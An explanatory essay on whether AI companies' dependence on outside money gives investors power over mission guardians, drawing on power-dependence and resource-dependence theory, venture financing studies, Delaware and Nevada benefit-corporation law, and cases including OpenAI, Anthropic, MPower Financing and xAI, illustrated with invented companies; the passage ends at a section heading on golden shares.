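# Investor dependence and the governance of AI companies

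## The argument and the financial terms it uses

Some of the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have unusual legal structures meant to keep a public purpose ahead of profit. These structures give power to mission guardians, who are people or bodies allowed to put the company's stated mission ahead of its investors' returns. The same companies need enormous sums for computing, and much of that money has come from investors. One argument about AI governance holds that whoever supplies the money will therefore shape the company's decisions more than the guardians do.

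Most of the evidence comes from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. Its business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects, and a nonprofit foundation appoints and can remove every director (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). In 2021, seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and a majority of its board is elected by a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

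Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with the US regulator before it sells shares to the public, shows how far Anthropic separates power from money. The trust's Class T shares elect most of the directors but carry no claim on profits. A single Class F share, which the founders hold through their own company, carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and also has no claim on profits. Class N shares, which belong mainly to business partners, carry full economic rights but no ordinary votes. In November 2026, investors still paid $81.3 billion for shares in the public offering and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). These investors have little say in the company, and the trustees who choose most of its board put up none of the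 money.

### The premises and two conclusions

The argument runs in five steps.

1. A company that burns cash, meaning that it pays out more than its business brings in, must keep obtaining money from outside.
2. Those who can refuse that money can set conditions for supplying it.
3. Their conditions favour financial returns.
4. A charter or a veto can block an act, but neither can supply money. Boards therefore anticipate what funders will accept.
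5. Once revenue covers spending, the company can stop asking investors. The power to refuse passes to its customers, who can stop buying.

The strong form of the conclusion, that legal structure is irrelevant and the company ends up doing what its funders want whatever its charter says, is false. OpenAI is a counterexample. In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without needing the investors' consent, and Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, judge that they nearly wiped the investors out. People cite the episode as a victory for investors because Altman was back within days and most of those directors were gone. But the directors' legal power mattered, even though they used it badly, because it let them put the investors' stake at risk.

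The weak form is that legal structure matters less while a company depends on outside money. This is the version worth testing, because its predictions could turn out false. If it is right, the same veto should constrain a company with five years of cash more than one with five months, and companies should be more likely to loosen their guardians' powers when they are raising money than at other times. If guardians at a company that didn't need investors gave way just as readily, funders could not be the explanation.

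### A small company's books

Larkspur, an invented company that sells translation software to hospitals, starts the year with $80 million in the bank. Of that, $60 million is equity, which investors paid in exchange for shares. The investors own part of the company, and Larkspur never has to pay them back. They gain only if it distributes profits or someone buys their shares for more than they paid. The other $20 million is debt, which Larkspur borrowed from a bank. It owes interest every year and must repay the full amount on a fixed date, however badly business goes.

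During the year Larkspur sells hospitals $50 million of software, but they pay slowly and only $42 million arrives by December. Salaries, power and rent cost $35 million, and interest costs $2 million. Larkspur also buys $40 million of servers, which should last four years. Its accountants record a sale when Larkspur delivers the software, whether or not the hospital has paid, and they spread the cost of the servers over the four years. The bank balance, however, changes only when Larkspur receives or pays money.

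| $ million | Profit | Cash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 50 | 42 |
| Salaries, power and rent | −35 | −35 |
| Servers | −10 | −40 |
| Interest | −2 | −2 |
| Result | +3 | −35 |

Larkspur can truthfully report a profit of $3 million before tax for a year in which its bank balance fell from $80 million to $45 million. Its cash burn, the cash it spent minus the cash the business brought in, was $35 million. Analysts often quote free cash flow instead, which is cash from operations minus spending on long-lived assets such as servers. Larkspur's cash from operations was 42 − 35 − 2 = $5 million and it spent $40 million on such assets, so its free cash flow was minus $35 million. Its runway, the time the remaining $45 million will last at this rate, is a little over fifteen months.

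Larkspur's investors hold cash-flow rights, here a claim on 60% of any profits or sale proceeds, but no votes. Its guardians, a trust of three retired doctors, hold one special share that carries no claim on profits but lets them appoint three of the five directors, which is a control right. Suppose the directors want to hold back a new product for six months of extra testing. The doctors approve, and the investors cannot vote the plan down. But the delay will reduce receipts by $10 million and shorten the runway from fifteen months to twelve, so the directors will have to go back to the investors sooner and with less to show them. Knowing this, a director may propose three months of testing instead, even if no investor has made a threat.

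Without the servers, Larkspur would have ended the year $5 million up. Investor dependence is a company's need for further outside money to carry out its plans, and directors can in principle choose smaller plans. The "must" in the first premise therefore means "must, if it wants to grow like this". A leading AI company seems to have little room to scale back. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME in 2024 that Anthropic's overwhelming priority was to keep up at the frontier. He expected that if its money ran out, the board would ask whether it had to partner with a big technology company or accept some other "poison pill".

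At Anthropic, the gap between profit and cash ran the other way and was much larger. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 but an accounting loss of about $80 billion. The loss arose because the company's rising value forced it to revalue notes that were in effect already shares, which used no cash. Phillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* that Anthropic lost roughly $23 billion in the third quarter on revenue of nearly $17 billion, and that a non-cash charge made up almost $22 billion of the loss. Its operating loss, which excludes that charge, was a little over $0.5 billion.

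Anthropic's cash and purchase commitments (contracts to pay for something in future, such as computing capacity, whether or not revenue arrives) are better measures of how badly it needs investors than either headline loss. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it before the share sale, which is strong evidence against any pressing dependence. Phillips puts the expected balance after the sale at roughly $200 billion and the commitments at roughly $900 billion, with about half due before the end of 2030. On those figures, some $250 billion must still come from customers or new funders within about four years to cover existing commitments alone. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports an expectation that the company will burn billions in its first years on the stock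 market. Anthropic can afford to refuse an investor today, but its ability to do so in 2029 depends on future sales.

### Who makes the argument, and who disputes it

More than one writer has made this argument. Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, made an early version of it during OpenAI's crisis. He is quoted in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* (Aspan, 2023) as writing that the board had all the governance rights and the investors had none, "But they have the money". Katharina Pistor reached a similar conclusion in The Jordan Times' *In AI, capital wins again*, arguing that capital prevailed even though Microsoft had put in $13 billion without formal control rights. Levine, though, went on to make a point about people, writing that legal control of OpenAI would be worth little if everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft.

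*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) gives the fullest scholarly account of how funders gain leverage and why boards give way to it. Venture capitalists invest in rounds, so their leverage grows as a young company's cash runs down. Weiss imagines a company with one product and one investor, run by a guardian who cares only about society's good. The investor will cut off all funding unless the company releases the product immediately, but a safety feature that takes time to build would add 10 to the product's value to society.

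If the product is worth 5 without the feature, the guardian releases it, because closing down would yield 0, and society loses the 10 that the feature would have added. If it is worth −5 without the feature, the guardian lets the company close, and society loses the finished version, which would have been worth 5. The threat makes no difference only if the product would do net harm even with the feature. This result doesn't require anyone to be corrupt or timid, but it does assume that the company has almost no money and no other investor to turn to. In Weiss's account, leverage depends on how much the company needs what the investor provides, so the example supports the weak conclusion but not the strong one.

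Funders have less power to set conditions when there are many of them, because a company loses almost nothing if one refuses to invest. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that investors at the scale it needed wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (quoted in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*). *AI Governance*, by the investment fund Variant, similarly argues that keeping control out of investors' reach protects a mission, but that control is also what investors are paying for. Yet Anthropic sold a record amount of stock while offering buyers very little control, and finished its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

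Commentators most often repeat the premise that funders press for returns. The Economist's Schumpeter column, in *Don’t be fooled. AI bosses are regular capitalists* (2026), argues that the industry now fixates on cash-flow targets instead of safety because investors demand returns. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, write that the capital behind AI "bets on speed" and so keeps companies from slowing down. Both are interpretations of incentives, and Weiss complicates them. Big technology companies often invest to get early access to a model or to sell more cloud computing, so "commercial advantage" would be safer wording than "financial returns". Donors want neither, but they have not given enough money. OpenAI's founders hoped for $1 billion in donations but had raised $137 million after three years, according to Griffin (2025), in *Who should control AI?*.

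The last premise, that power passes to customers, is the least developed. Phillips writes that Anthropic's own business will eventually have to cover its computing costs. The claim that customers would then gain the power investors once had is an inference from that statement.

Some critics think investors are the wrong group to focus on. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes the leverage to "superstakeholders", the employees and computing suppliers who hold large equity stakes. They can cripple an AI company by withdrawing their labor or computing, which an ordinary shareholder cannot do. This explains the events of November 2023 better than an account of investors alone. Employees are not funders, but they hold their stakes partly because money was short. According to the chapter, young companies have too little cash to pay for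 scarce staff and computing, and banks will not lend to them, so they pay in shares.

Fried and Reiter accept the usual worry that guardians will do too little, but they argue that guardians can also do too much. Their main case is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors announced in 2021, against the wishes of its owner, Unilever, that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Unilever lost billions in market value in the fight that followed. In 2022 it overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling permanently. The case further weakens the strong conclusion because people with no money of their own at stake did the owner great damage, even though the owner eventually got its way.

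Variant also disputes the strong conclusion, because precise vetoes, and control held by people who do not profit from a sale, have protected missions elsewhere. One example is the clothing company Patagonia, which put all its voting stock in a trust. Patagonia's founder had never taken outside money, and Variant adds that a laboratory raising billions could not do the same on its first day without scaring off investors.

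## Why suppliers of money gain power over companies that need it

Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that power is a property of a relation between two parties, so saying that someone has power means little until we add over whom. The same bank, for example, may dictate terms to one borrower and compete hard for another. Emerson wrote that sociologists repeatedly made the mistake of treating power as something a party owns, and people often describe investors the same way.

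Emerson located power in the other side's need. A depends on B more heavily the more A wants something that B can help it get, and less heavily the easier it is for A to get that thing elsewhere. He defined B's power over A as the amount of resistance from A that B could potentially overcome, and he set the two equal:

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

His example from finance is a home builder and a loan agency. The more the builder wants the house, and therefore the capital, the more the builder depends on the agency. That dependence falls as other agencies become willing to lend. The cost of borrowing elsewhere also matters, since a second lender who charges far more than the first reduces the first lender's power only a little.

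On this definition, power is a potential that its holder may never use. French and Raven's *The Bases of Social Power* (1959) had likewise defined it as the most influence one party could exert over another, even if it often chooses to exert less. Emerson added that power becomes visible only when someone makes a demand that the other side would rather refuse. When a company and its main investor have no open conflict, it is therefore hard to tell how much power the investor has. The investor may have none, may never have needed to use it, or may want the same thing as the company.

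An investor can also depend on the company it funds. One that has put billions into an AI company can withhold the next payment, but if the company then fails, the investor's shares become worthless. Emerson wrote a second equation for A's power over B and argued that equal power does not cancel out, since each side can still exert a great deal of control over the other. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) found that mutual dependence drove mergers between US public companies from 1985 to 2000, while an imbalance of power hindered them. As Gulati and Sytch (2007) summarize the reasoning, both conditions give a company a motive to absorb whoever constrains it, but a weaker company can overcome a stronger partner's resistance more easily when the partner needs it too. The size of an investor's stake is thus a poor guide to its leverage, because a large stake also makes the investor depend on the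 company.

In Emerson's scheme, a weaker party can restore the balance by wanting the resource less, finding other sources, making the stronger party value the relationship more, or joining with others in its position so that the stronger party has no alternative. An AI company could shrink its training plans, court more investors, sell its backers a product they come to rely on, or bargain alongside its rivals. Emerson separates these from what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving way is less painful but remains just as dependent. A board that persuades itself that six weeks of testing is as good as six months may have done this.

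### Resource dependence theory

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) applied this reasoning to whole organizations in *The External Control of Organizations*, and scholars call the result resource dependence theory. An organization needs resources, and the other organizations that hold many of them can therefore constrain it. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, the importance of a resource, discretion over its allocation and concentration of control over it are among the factors that determine how dependent an organization is.

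A resource can be important because it makes up a large share of what an organization uses, or because the organization couldn't operate without it. Electricity is a small part of an office's costs, but few offices can function without it. Outside money may be important in both ways for an AI company that is spending its cash quickly.

Discretion is the power to decide who gets the resource and how they use it. Shareholders give up most of this discretion once they pay, so a shareholder without votes has leverage mainly over the next round of funding. An investor contractually bound to pay next year also has little left to withhold. Concentration depends on how easily the organization could replace one source with another.

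The theory applies whether or not funders want profit. The book's two case studies, one on Israeli managers and one on American defense contractors, both concern control by governments. In the Israeli study, managers said how much return they would give up to invest in a development area that the government had created. A company that depends on a government could therefore accept a lower return than it could earn elsewhere. The claim that AI companies' funders press them to make money therefore needs separate evidence.

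Pfeffer and Salancik also stressed that outsiders' demands conflict, so no organization can satisfy them all. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) describes this as the most distinctive and most neglected part of the theory. An AI company may face investors who want an early release, hospitals that want a reliable product, and researchers who will resign over a careless release. Its directors can sometimes use one demand as a reason to refuse another.

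Wry and colleagues examined every study that cited the book in 29 leading journals between 1978 and 2011. Most of the citations were a formality, and Pfeffer himself had complained in 2003 that the theory had become little more than a metaphor. But when researchers tested hypotheses drawn from the theory about mergers, joint ventures, shared directors and the replacement of executives, the results largely supported them. This is decent evidence that companies act to manage their dependence, but weaker evidence about mission guardians, because none of those topics involves a guardian giving up a mission for lack of money.

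Wry and colleagues also point out that power inside an organization goes to the people best equipped to deal with outside demands. In an AI company, a chief executive whom investors trust may therefore gain power relative to a trust or foundation that cannot raise money, even if no investor ever speaks to the people who run it.

### Contracts with gaps

Economists reach a similar conclusion by studying contracts. An investor and an AI company might try to agree in advance on when the company may delay a release for safety. But they cannot list every possible danger, and a judge could not easily tell whether a particular test had been necessary. Economists call such a contract incomplete, and they say that control belongs to whoever has the right to decide the matters it leaves open.

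In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Aghion and Bolton (1992) modeled a relationship between an entrepreneur with no money and a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also cares about other things. Aghion and Bolton asked who should have control when no contract can make the two want the same outcome.

Larkspur, the invented company that sells translation software to hospitals, illustrates the logic. Its founder needs $10 million from an investor to build a new product, and the investor will receive all the money the product earns. The founder also wants to keep serving small rural hospitals, and the table expresses the value of doing so in money. Good and bad conditions are equally likely.

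| Conditions | Plan | Money to investor ($ million) | Value to founder ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Keep serving rural hospitals | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Good | Sell the product to a rival | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Bad | Keep serving rural hospitals | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Bad | Sell the product to a rival | 8 | 0 | 8 |

If the founder always decides, she never sells. The investor expects (16 + 2) ÷ 2 = $9 million, less than the $10 million it would put in, so it refuses. If the investor always decides, it always sells and expects $13 million, but selling in good conditions loses $4 million of combined value. If control passes to the investor only in bad conditions, it expects (16 + 8) ÷ 2 = $12 million, so it funds the product, and the better plan goes ahead in both good and bad conditions.

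With ordinary debt, roughly speaking, the lender has little say while the borrower keeps paying but can take over after a default. Aghion and Bolton's main result concerns the advantages of this kind of shift in control, though Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that the result holds only if a further condition is met.

In the model, the entrepreneur can keep more control and still raise the money when the project has better prospects and the conflict over how to run it is milder. A company whose shares are in high demand should therefore be able to sell them with few votes attached. The entrepreneur's role is also an imperfect fit for a mission guardian, because Larkspur's founder enjoys the non-monetary reward herself, while a guardian is there to protect people who are not party to the contract. An arrangement that is efficient for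 the investor and founder could still be bad for everyone else.

### Paying in stages

Venture capitalists usually fund a young company in rounds, and before each one they can review the company's progress and decline to continue. They don't need a vote or board seat to do this, so even a guardian with full legal control can come under pressure. In a post for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Weiss writes that moving formal control of an AI start-up to a guardian does little about the informal influence of those who supply capital, talent, computing power and data.

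Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, tested when investors keep tight control over companies by measuring how often a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies had to return for money. Funding rounds were closer together in industries with more research spending, fewer tangible assets, and higher market values relative to the assets on companies' books. In these industries, outsiders have the most trouble judging a company's progress and would recover the least if it failed. The venture capitalists gathered information periodically and kept the option to stop funding projects that were unlikely to go public.

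A leading AI company spends heavily on research and has a market value far above the worth of its assets, so Gompers's results would suggest frequent financing rounds and close monitoring. If the company owns many data centers, however, his results would suggest less frequent rounds and looser monitoring. His sample also consists of companies that venture capitalists could afford to abandon, and an investor may not be able to afford to abandon a company that makes up a large part of its fortune. Paying in stages also gives up some of the efficiency of financing up front, and in a model by Roth, the best path depends on whether the value of waiting outweighs that loss. A company that must commit to computing capacity years ahead may have a good argument for getting its money early.

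In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) examined the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies between December 1986 and April 1999. In the median round, investors committed $4.5 million, of which the company received $3.6 million immediately. Investors held roughly half of the cash-flow rights, founders held 30%, and employees and others held the rest.

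Investors often shared control with founders, and gained more of it when the company performed badly. Investors held a majority of board seats in 25% of the financings and founders in 14%. In the other 61%, neither side had a majority, and outsiders acceptable to both could cast the deciding votes. Investors had most of the shareholder votes in 53% of financings if the company met its targets, and in 69% if it missed them. One contract gave them voting control if earnings fell below an agreed level, and another gave them three more board seats if the company's net worth dropped too far. In almost 15% of financings, investors released only part of the money at the start, and in two of those they paid 5% of it.

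Good results moved control back towards the founders. In 95% of financings, the investors' special shares would turn into ordinary ones if the company went public at a high enough price, typically three times what the investors had paid. They would keep their share of the value but lose their extra powers.

Two findings support the idea that companies give up control when they need money. Investors were almost 30% more likely to have full voting control at companies that had no revenue yet. Investors also gained control as time passed after the first round, which Kaplan and Strömberg explain as founders giving up both control and ownership in exchange for more money.

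The study shows what terms investors and founders can agree to, and that they often tie control to the company's condition, but it can't show how much leverage an investor has over an AI company that raises tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR, about 18,000 times the median round in the sample, and its many buyers could not each negotiate terms. The venture firms were not a random sample, and the data cover only 59% of the rounds that the companies completed. Kaplan and Strömberg also sort board seats into those of investors, founders and agreed outsiders, with no category for directors appointed to protect a company's mission.

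### Eighteen months of money

Tern, an invented AI laboratory, has $60 billion in cash and burns $40 billion a year, or about $3.3 billion a month. At that rate, it has a runway of 18 months before the cash runs out.

Tern's safety team finds a problem in a new model, and the board considers delaying the release by six months. The model would bring in $2 billion a month more than it costs to run, so the delay would cost Tern $12 billion. At a burn rate of $3.33 billion a month, that is 3.6 months of runway, so Tern would run out of money after 14.4 months instead of 18. If customers moved to a rival in the meantime and the $2 billion a month never arrived, it would run out after little more than 11 months.

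Suppose Tern needs $40 billion for the following year. A simple measure of a funder's leverage is the shortfall Tern would face if that funder refused.

| Possible funders | Most that each can supply | Tern's shortfall if one refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Ten | $8 billion | None |
| Ten | $4 billion | $4 billion |

If Tern has only one possible funder, its board must take seriously that funder's request to drop the delay. If Tern needs $40 billion and ten funders can each supply $8 billion, it can ignore one funder's objection, because the other nine could provide $72 billion. Having ten funders helps only if together they can supply more than Tern needs. If each can supply just $4 billion, Tern needs all ten, and any one of them can withhold a tenth of its budget.

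Whether investors share the same objections matters as much as whether they have spare money. If all ten dislike the delay and each separately decides not to invest, Tern is $40 billion short, just as if a single funder had refused. The terms of replacement funding also matter. If the other nine would replace a refusing investor's money at an extra cost of $1 billion, that investor can extract concessions worth up to $1 billion.

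If a sole funder already owns $50 billion of Tern's shares, refusing to fund the company and forcing it to close would put all of that at risk to prevent a delay that costs Tern $12 billion. The board might reasonably doubt a threat to refuse. A threat to offer less money, or to offer it later, is easier to believe because the funder would risk much less by carrying it out.

### A formula for outside money

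Runway depends on a company's savings. Economists who want to compare industries often use a different figure, which Rajan and Zingales (1996), in *Financial Dependence and Growth*, made popular:

external dependence = (capital spending − operating cash flow) ÷ capital spending

Capital spending here means spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. In the year described earlier, Larkspur spent $40 million on servers and had $5 million of operating cash flow. That cash flow left $35 million of the spending uncovered, so Larkspur's external dependence was 35 ÷ 40, or 87.5%.

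Rajan and Zingales studied whether developed financial markets help economies grow. They measured how much US manufacturing industries depended on outside finance in the 1980s, using the median listed company in each industry. They assumed that this dependence reflected technology, because some industries have bigger projects or wait longer for cash to come in, and that it would be similar in other countries. They found that industries that needed more outside finance grew disproportionately faster in countries with more developed financial markets.

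von Furstenberg and von Kalckreuth (2006), in *Dependence on external finance*, questioned the measure itself. They built an alternative from total figures for 21 US manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1997, and it matched the original only weakly. Features of the industries that might count as structural or technological, such as how fast their equipment wore out, explained little of the difference. They also pointed out that the suggested causes may matter only while a company is starting up or growing in a spurt. A high figure for an AI company may therefore reflect its current plans more than anything inherent in building AI.

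The formula also gives very different results for rented and owned computing. Suppose Tern owns its data centers, spends $35 billion on them in a year and has operating cash flow of minus $5 billion. Its external dependence is 40 ÷ 35, or about 1.1. If it rents nearly all its computing instead, the rent counts as an operating cost. Its capital spending might then be $2 billion and its operating cash flow minus $38 billion, which raises its external dependence to 20 even though it burns $40 billion in both cases. The formula leaves out Tern's $60 billion of savings, its debts and purchase commitments, and the number of investors who would like to fund it.

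### Four situations that look alike

An AI company that needs money can be in several different situations, each of which would leave different evidence. Writers often overlook these differences and conclude from the need alone that the company's investors are in charge.

A company's need for money is the easiest condition to establish, because its accounts show its cash, its burn rate, and the debts and purchase commitments that fall due. But they do not show how much of its planned spending the company could give up. A better test is to ask what its managers would cancel if it raised no new money for two years, and whether customers would notice.

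A company can need money badly without needing any particular funder. Signs that it could replace a funder include offers it turned down, investors who wanted more shares than they could get, and a small gap between the best offer and the next one. The strongest evidence would be a case in which a funder refused and the company replaced it within weeks. A long list of investors is weaker evidence, because they may all follow one investor's lead. Contracts can also narrow a company's choices, for instance by letting an investor block new backers or pay in computing credits that work only in its own data centers.

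Funding agreements, letters, board minutes and court filings can contain evidence of investors' demands. Some demands are open, as when OpenAI's investors tied part of their money to a change in its legal structure. But when a company meets a demand, that does not always show that investors have power over it. Emerson's definition of power requires some resistance to overcome, so it matters what the board intended to do before the demand arrived. Executives may also blame investors for changes they themselves wanted.

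Compliance is hardest to detect when it comes before any demand, and the argument about AI companies depends heavily on this kind of compliance. If directors shorten a safety test because they expect investors to object to a longer one, the record looks the same as it would if investors had no influence. The directors may also be wrong about what investors want. Pfeffer and Salancik argued that managers interpret the outside world selectively, according to their training and experience, so a board could give in to pressure that investors would not have applied.

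Pfeffer and Salancik also list conditions that make an organization more likely to comply with an outsider's demands. One is that the outsider can see whether it has complied. Investors can easily see a release date or a quarter's sales, but not how carefully a team examined its test results. If companies act on what they expect investors to want, their decisions about timing should change more than their decisions about the quality of testing that investors can't easily see.

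The best evidence would come from a change in runway that had nothing to do with safety. Suppose Tern's board allowed six months of testing when it had 30 months of cash and three months when it had 14, for models that its own staff rated equally dangerous, and no investor had said anything. That would point to the board anticipating what investors wanted. If it allowed three months both times, the directors' own views or their fear of rivals would be a better explanation. Internal drafts would also help, especially a board paper that proposed cutting the testing and mentioned the next funding round. But directors who have gone through what Emerson called cost reduction sincerely believe that three months is enough and will say so under oath. Only the pattern across many decisions could show that the cash balance influenced them.

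## Public-benefit charters, golden shares and vetoes: what each can and cannot do

Companies use different legal devices to protect a mission. A duty obliges directors to consider certain interests. A power to appoint lets its holder choose directors. A power to block lets its holder refuse a particular act, such as a sale or a plant closure, whatever the directors think of it. A company can have any one of these devices without the others, and a shortage of money affects each differently, although discussions of AI companies often call them all "control".

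Suppose Larkspur, the invented translation company, became a PBC. Its directors would then have to consider patients as well as investors when deciding how long to test a product. The doctors' trust, which appoints three of the five directors, could replace directors who ignored patients, but it could not order a longer test itself. If the trust could also veto any sale of the company, it could stop Larkspur from selling itself to an insurer, but it could not use that veto to require more testing.

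| Device | Who has it | Who can enforce it | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to balance interests (Delaware PBC) | The directors owe it | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The board proposes a charter amendment and a majority of the voting stock approves it |
| Power to appoint directors | A parent body, trust or government, often through a special share | The holder, in court if the company refuses to seat its choice | The holder gives it up, or the charter lets others end it |
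| Power to block | Usually the holder of a special share | The holder, who can ask a court to stop the act | It expires, the holder waives it or a court strikes it down |

McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, put most weight on the power to appoint directors, because it affects who makes the decisions. Benefit corporations rely instead on statements of purpose, duties and disclosure, all of which a company that cares only about profit can treat as a pretext. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point to Denmark, where foundations own many ordinary businesses and no shareholder can remove the foundation's board. Most studies find that these businesses perform about as well as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk. The evidence on their social performance is scarcer but also favorable.

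A board that answers to nobody outside it therefore does not necessarily run a company badly. The Danish evidence is less informative about a company that must keep selling new shares. McDonnell and Rozenshtein themselves expect for-profit companies to raise more money than mission-led laboratories and push those laboratories to become more like their rivals.

### The duty in Delaware law

Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so its version of the PBC matters most. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a company to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. It does not rank that benefit against the other interests that directors must balance, so a board could comply while nearly always favoring shareholders or nearly always favoring the public. At least every two years, the company must give shareholders a statement of its progress,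 measured against standards the board chose. It has to publish the statement only if its charter or bylaws require it.

Directors have strong protection. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) compares this to the business judgment rule, under which judges defer to directors' informed and honest decisions unless those decisions waste the company's assets. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest, so a director can hold a fortune in stock and still get this protection when trading safety against profit.

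The people the mission is supposed to help cannot enforce it. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit, so someone harmed by an AI system could not sue the board for failing to balance their interests against those of shareholders. Only shareholders can sue, and only if together they own at least 2% of the company. At a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

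A 2% stake in a private company worth $100 billion is worth $2 billion, which few people outside the company's funders could hold. At Anthropic's first-day market value of $1.75 trillion, a $2 million stake is about a millionth of the company. Going public therefore let a few safety-minded shareholders pool their stock and bring a case, though shareholders who wanted less spent on safety could do the same.

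Variant writes that no court has ever held a company to its public-benefit mission, and that the only remedy would be an order to change course. It attributes the lack of enforcement to missions so broad that no fact could show a breach. But Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, report that Delaware had no direct case law on these corporations until July 2026, so courts there had hardly begun to test the public-benefit duty.

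It has become easier for a company to stop being a PBC. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) section required holders of two-thirds of the voting stock to approve a company's becoming a PBC, and a similar vote applied to leaving. Delaware abolished both requirements in 2020, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Under the ordinary rule for changing a charter, which now applies, the board proposes the amendment and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it, unless the charter requires more. Because the board has to act first, a guardian who appoints most of the directors can keep the company a PBC even if every investor wants to change that. Without such a guardian, the founders and investors can together drop the public-benefit duty at any time.

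### A benefit corporation runs short of cash

The first Delaware ruling on directors' duties at a PBC concerned MPower Financing, which badly needed money. MPower lends to international students, and its stated mission is to give them access to finance for their education. As Cooley recounts, it tried and failed to sell new shares in late 2024, and its loan agreements required it to have at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025. Two of its lenders offered to put in more money. MPower already owed them roughly $109 million, and they held 25.5% of its common stock.

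In return they wanted the right to turn their existing loans into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 in the previous round, in 2021, so each dollar of debt would buy nearly seven times as many shares as a dollar did then. Full conversion would give the lenders about 85% of the company. A separate agreement let them name seven directors, a majority of the board. It also gave them vetoes over new shares, borrowing, mergers, charter changes, the hiring and firing of managers, and any bankruptcy filing.

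A committee of independent directors looked for cheaper financing, then approved the deal, and other shareholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price reasonably available under the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case. In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule cannot govern directors of a public benefit corporation, who must balance price against other interests. He left open whether courts should still examine such a sale more closely than an everyday decision, and dismissed the claims because the statute protects informed, disinterested directors. The shareholders had complained only that the search for a better offer was too thin. Cooley points out that the directors won because the shareholders had not alleged that the committee failed to inform itself about students or the mission, so the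 directors never had to prove that they had balanced anything.

MPower is a nearly pure example of funders using a company's need for cash to gain control. The public-benefit form did not stop them, and it made the transfer harder for the other shareholders to challenge. However, nobody in the case claimed that the lenders would abandon the students, so it provides no evidence about whether the mission suffered.

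The ruling could also help a guardian. A PBC board choosing between two buyers may accept less money from the one with the better safety record, whereas directors of an ordinary company could not justify that choice once they had put control up for sale. But the law does not require this choice, so a PBC board could still take the higher price as long as it first informed itself about the other interests.

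### How xAI left the form

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, used Nevada's version of the benefit corporation. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, traces what happened. xAI incorporated in March 2023 as an ordinary company and became a benefit corporation the next month, with a stated purpose of having a positive impact on society and the environment. In May 2024 it ended that status without publicity. When it sued OpenAI in November 2024 it nevertheless described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation, and it did so again as late as May 2025.

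Nevada makes it harder than Delaware does for a company to give up benefit-corporation status. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter requires the approval of holders of two-thirds of every class of shares, including classes that normally have no vote. Holders of just over a third of any one class could therefore have kept xAI a benefit corporation. This rule protects a mission only if someone who cares about the mission owns enough shares to block the change, and xAI's owners were its founder and investors.

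Nevada also lets only certain parties sue over the mission: the company, its directors, shareholders with at least 2% of a class of shares, owners of at least 5% of a parent company and anyone else named in the charter. The charter could name an independent safety organization, but its right to sue would last only as long as the company remained a benefit corporation. A benefit corporation must also post an annual report on its website, if it has a website. Outsiders who noticed that a report was missing could not sue over it.

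xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in the same month that it dropped its status. This fits the prediction that companies loosen their commitments when they are raising money. But the timing does not show that investors asked for the change, and Musk may simply have wanted fewer obligations.

### Golden shares in Britain and at U.S. Steel

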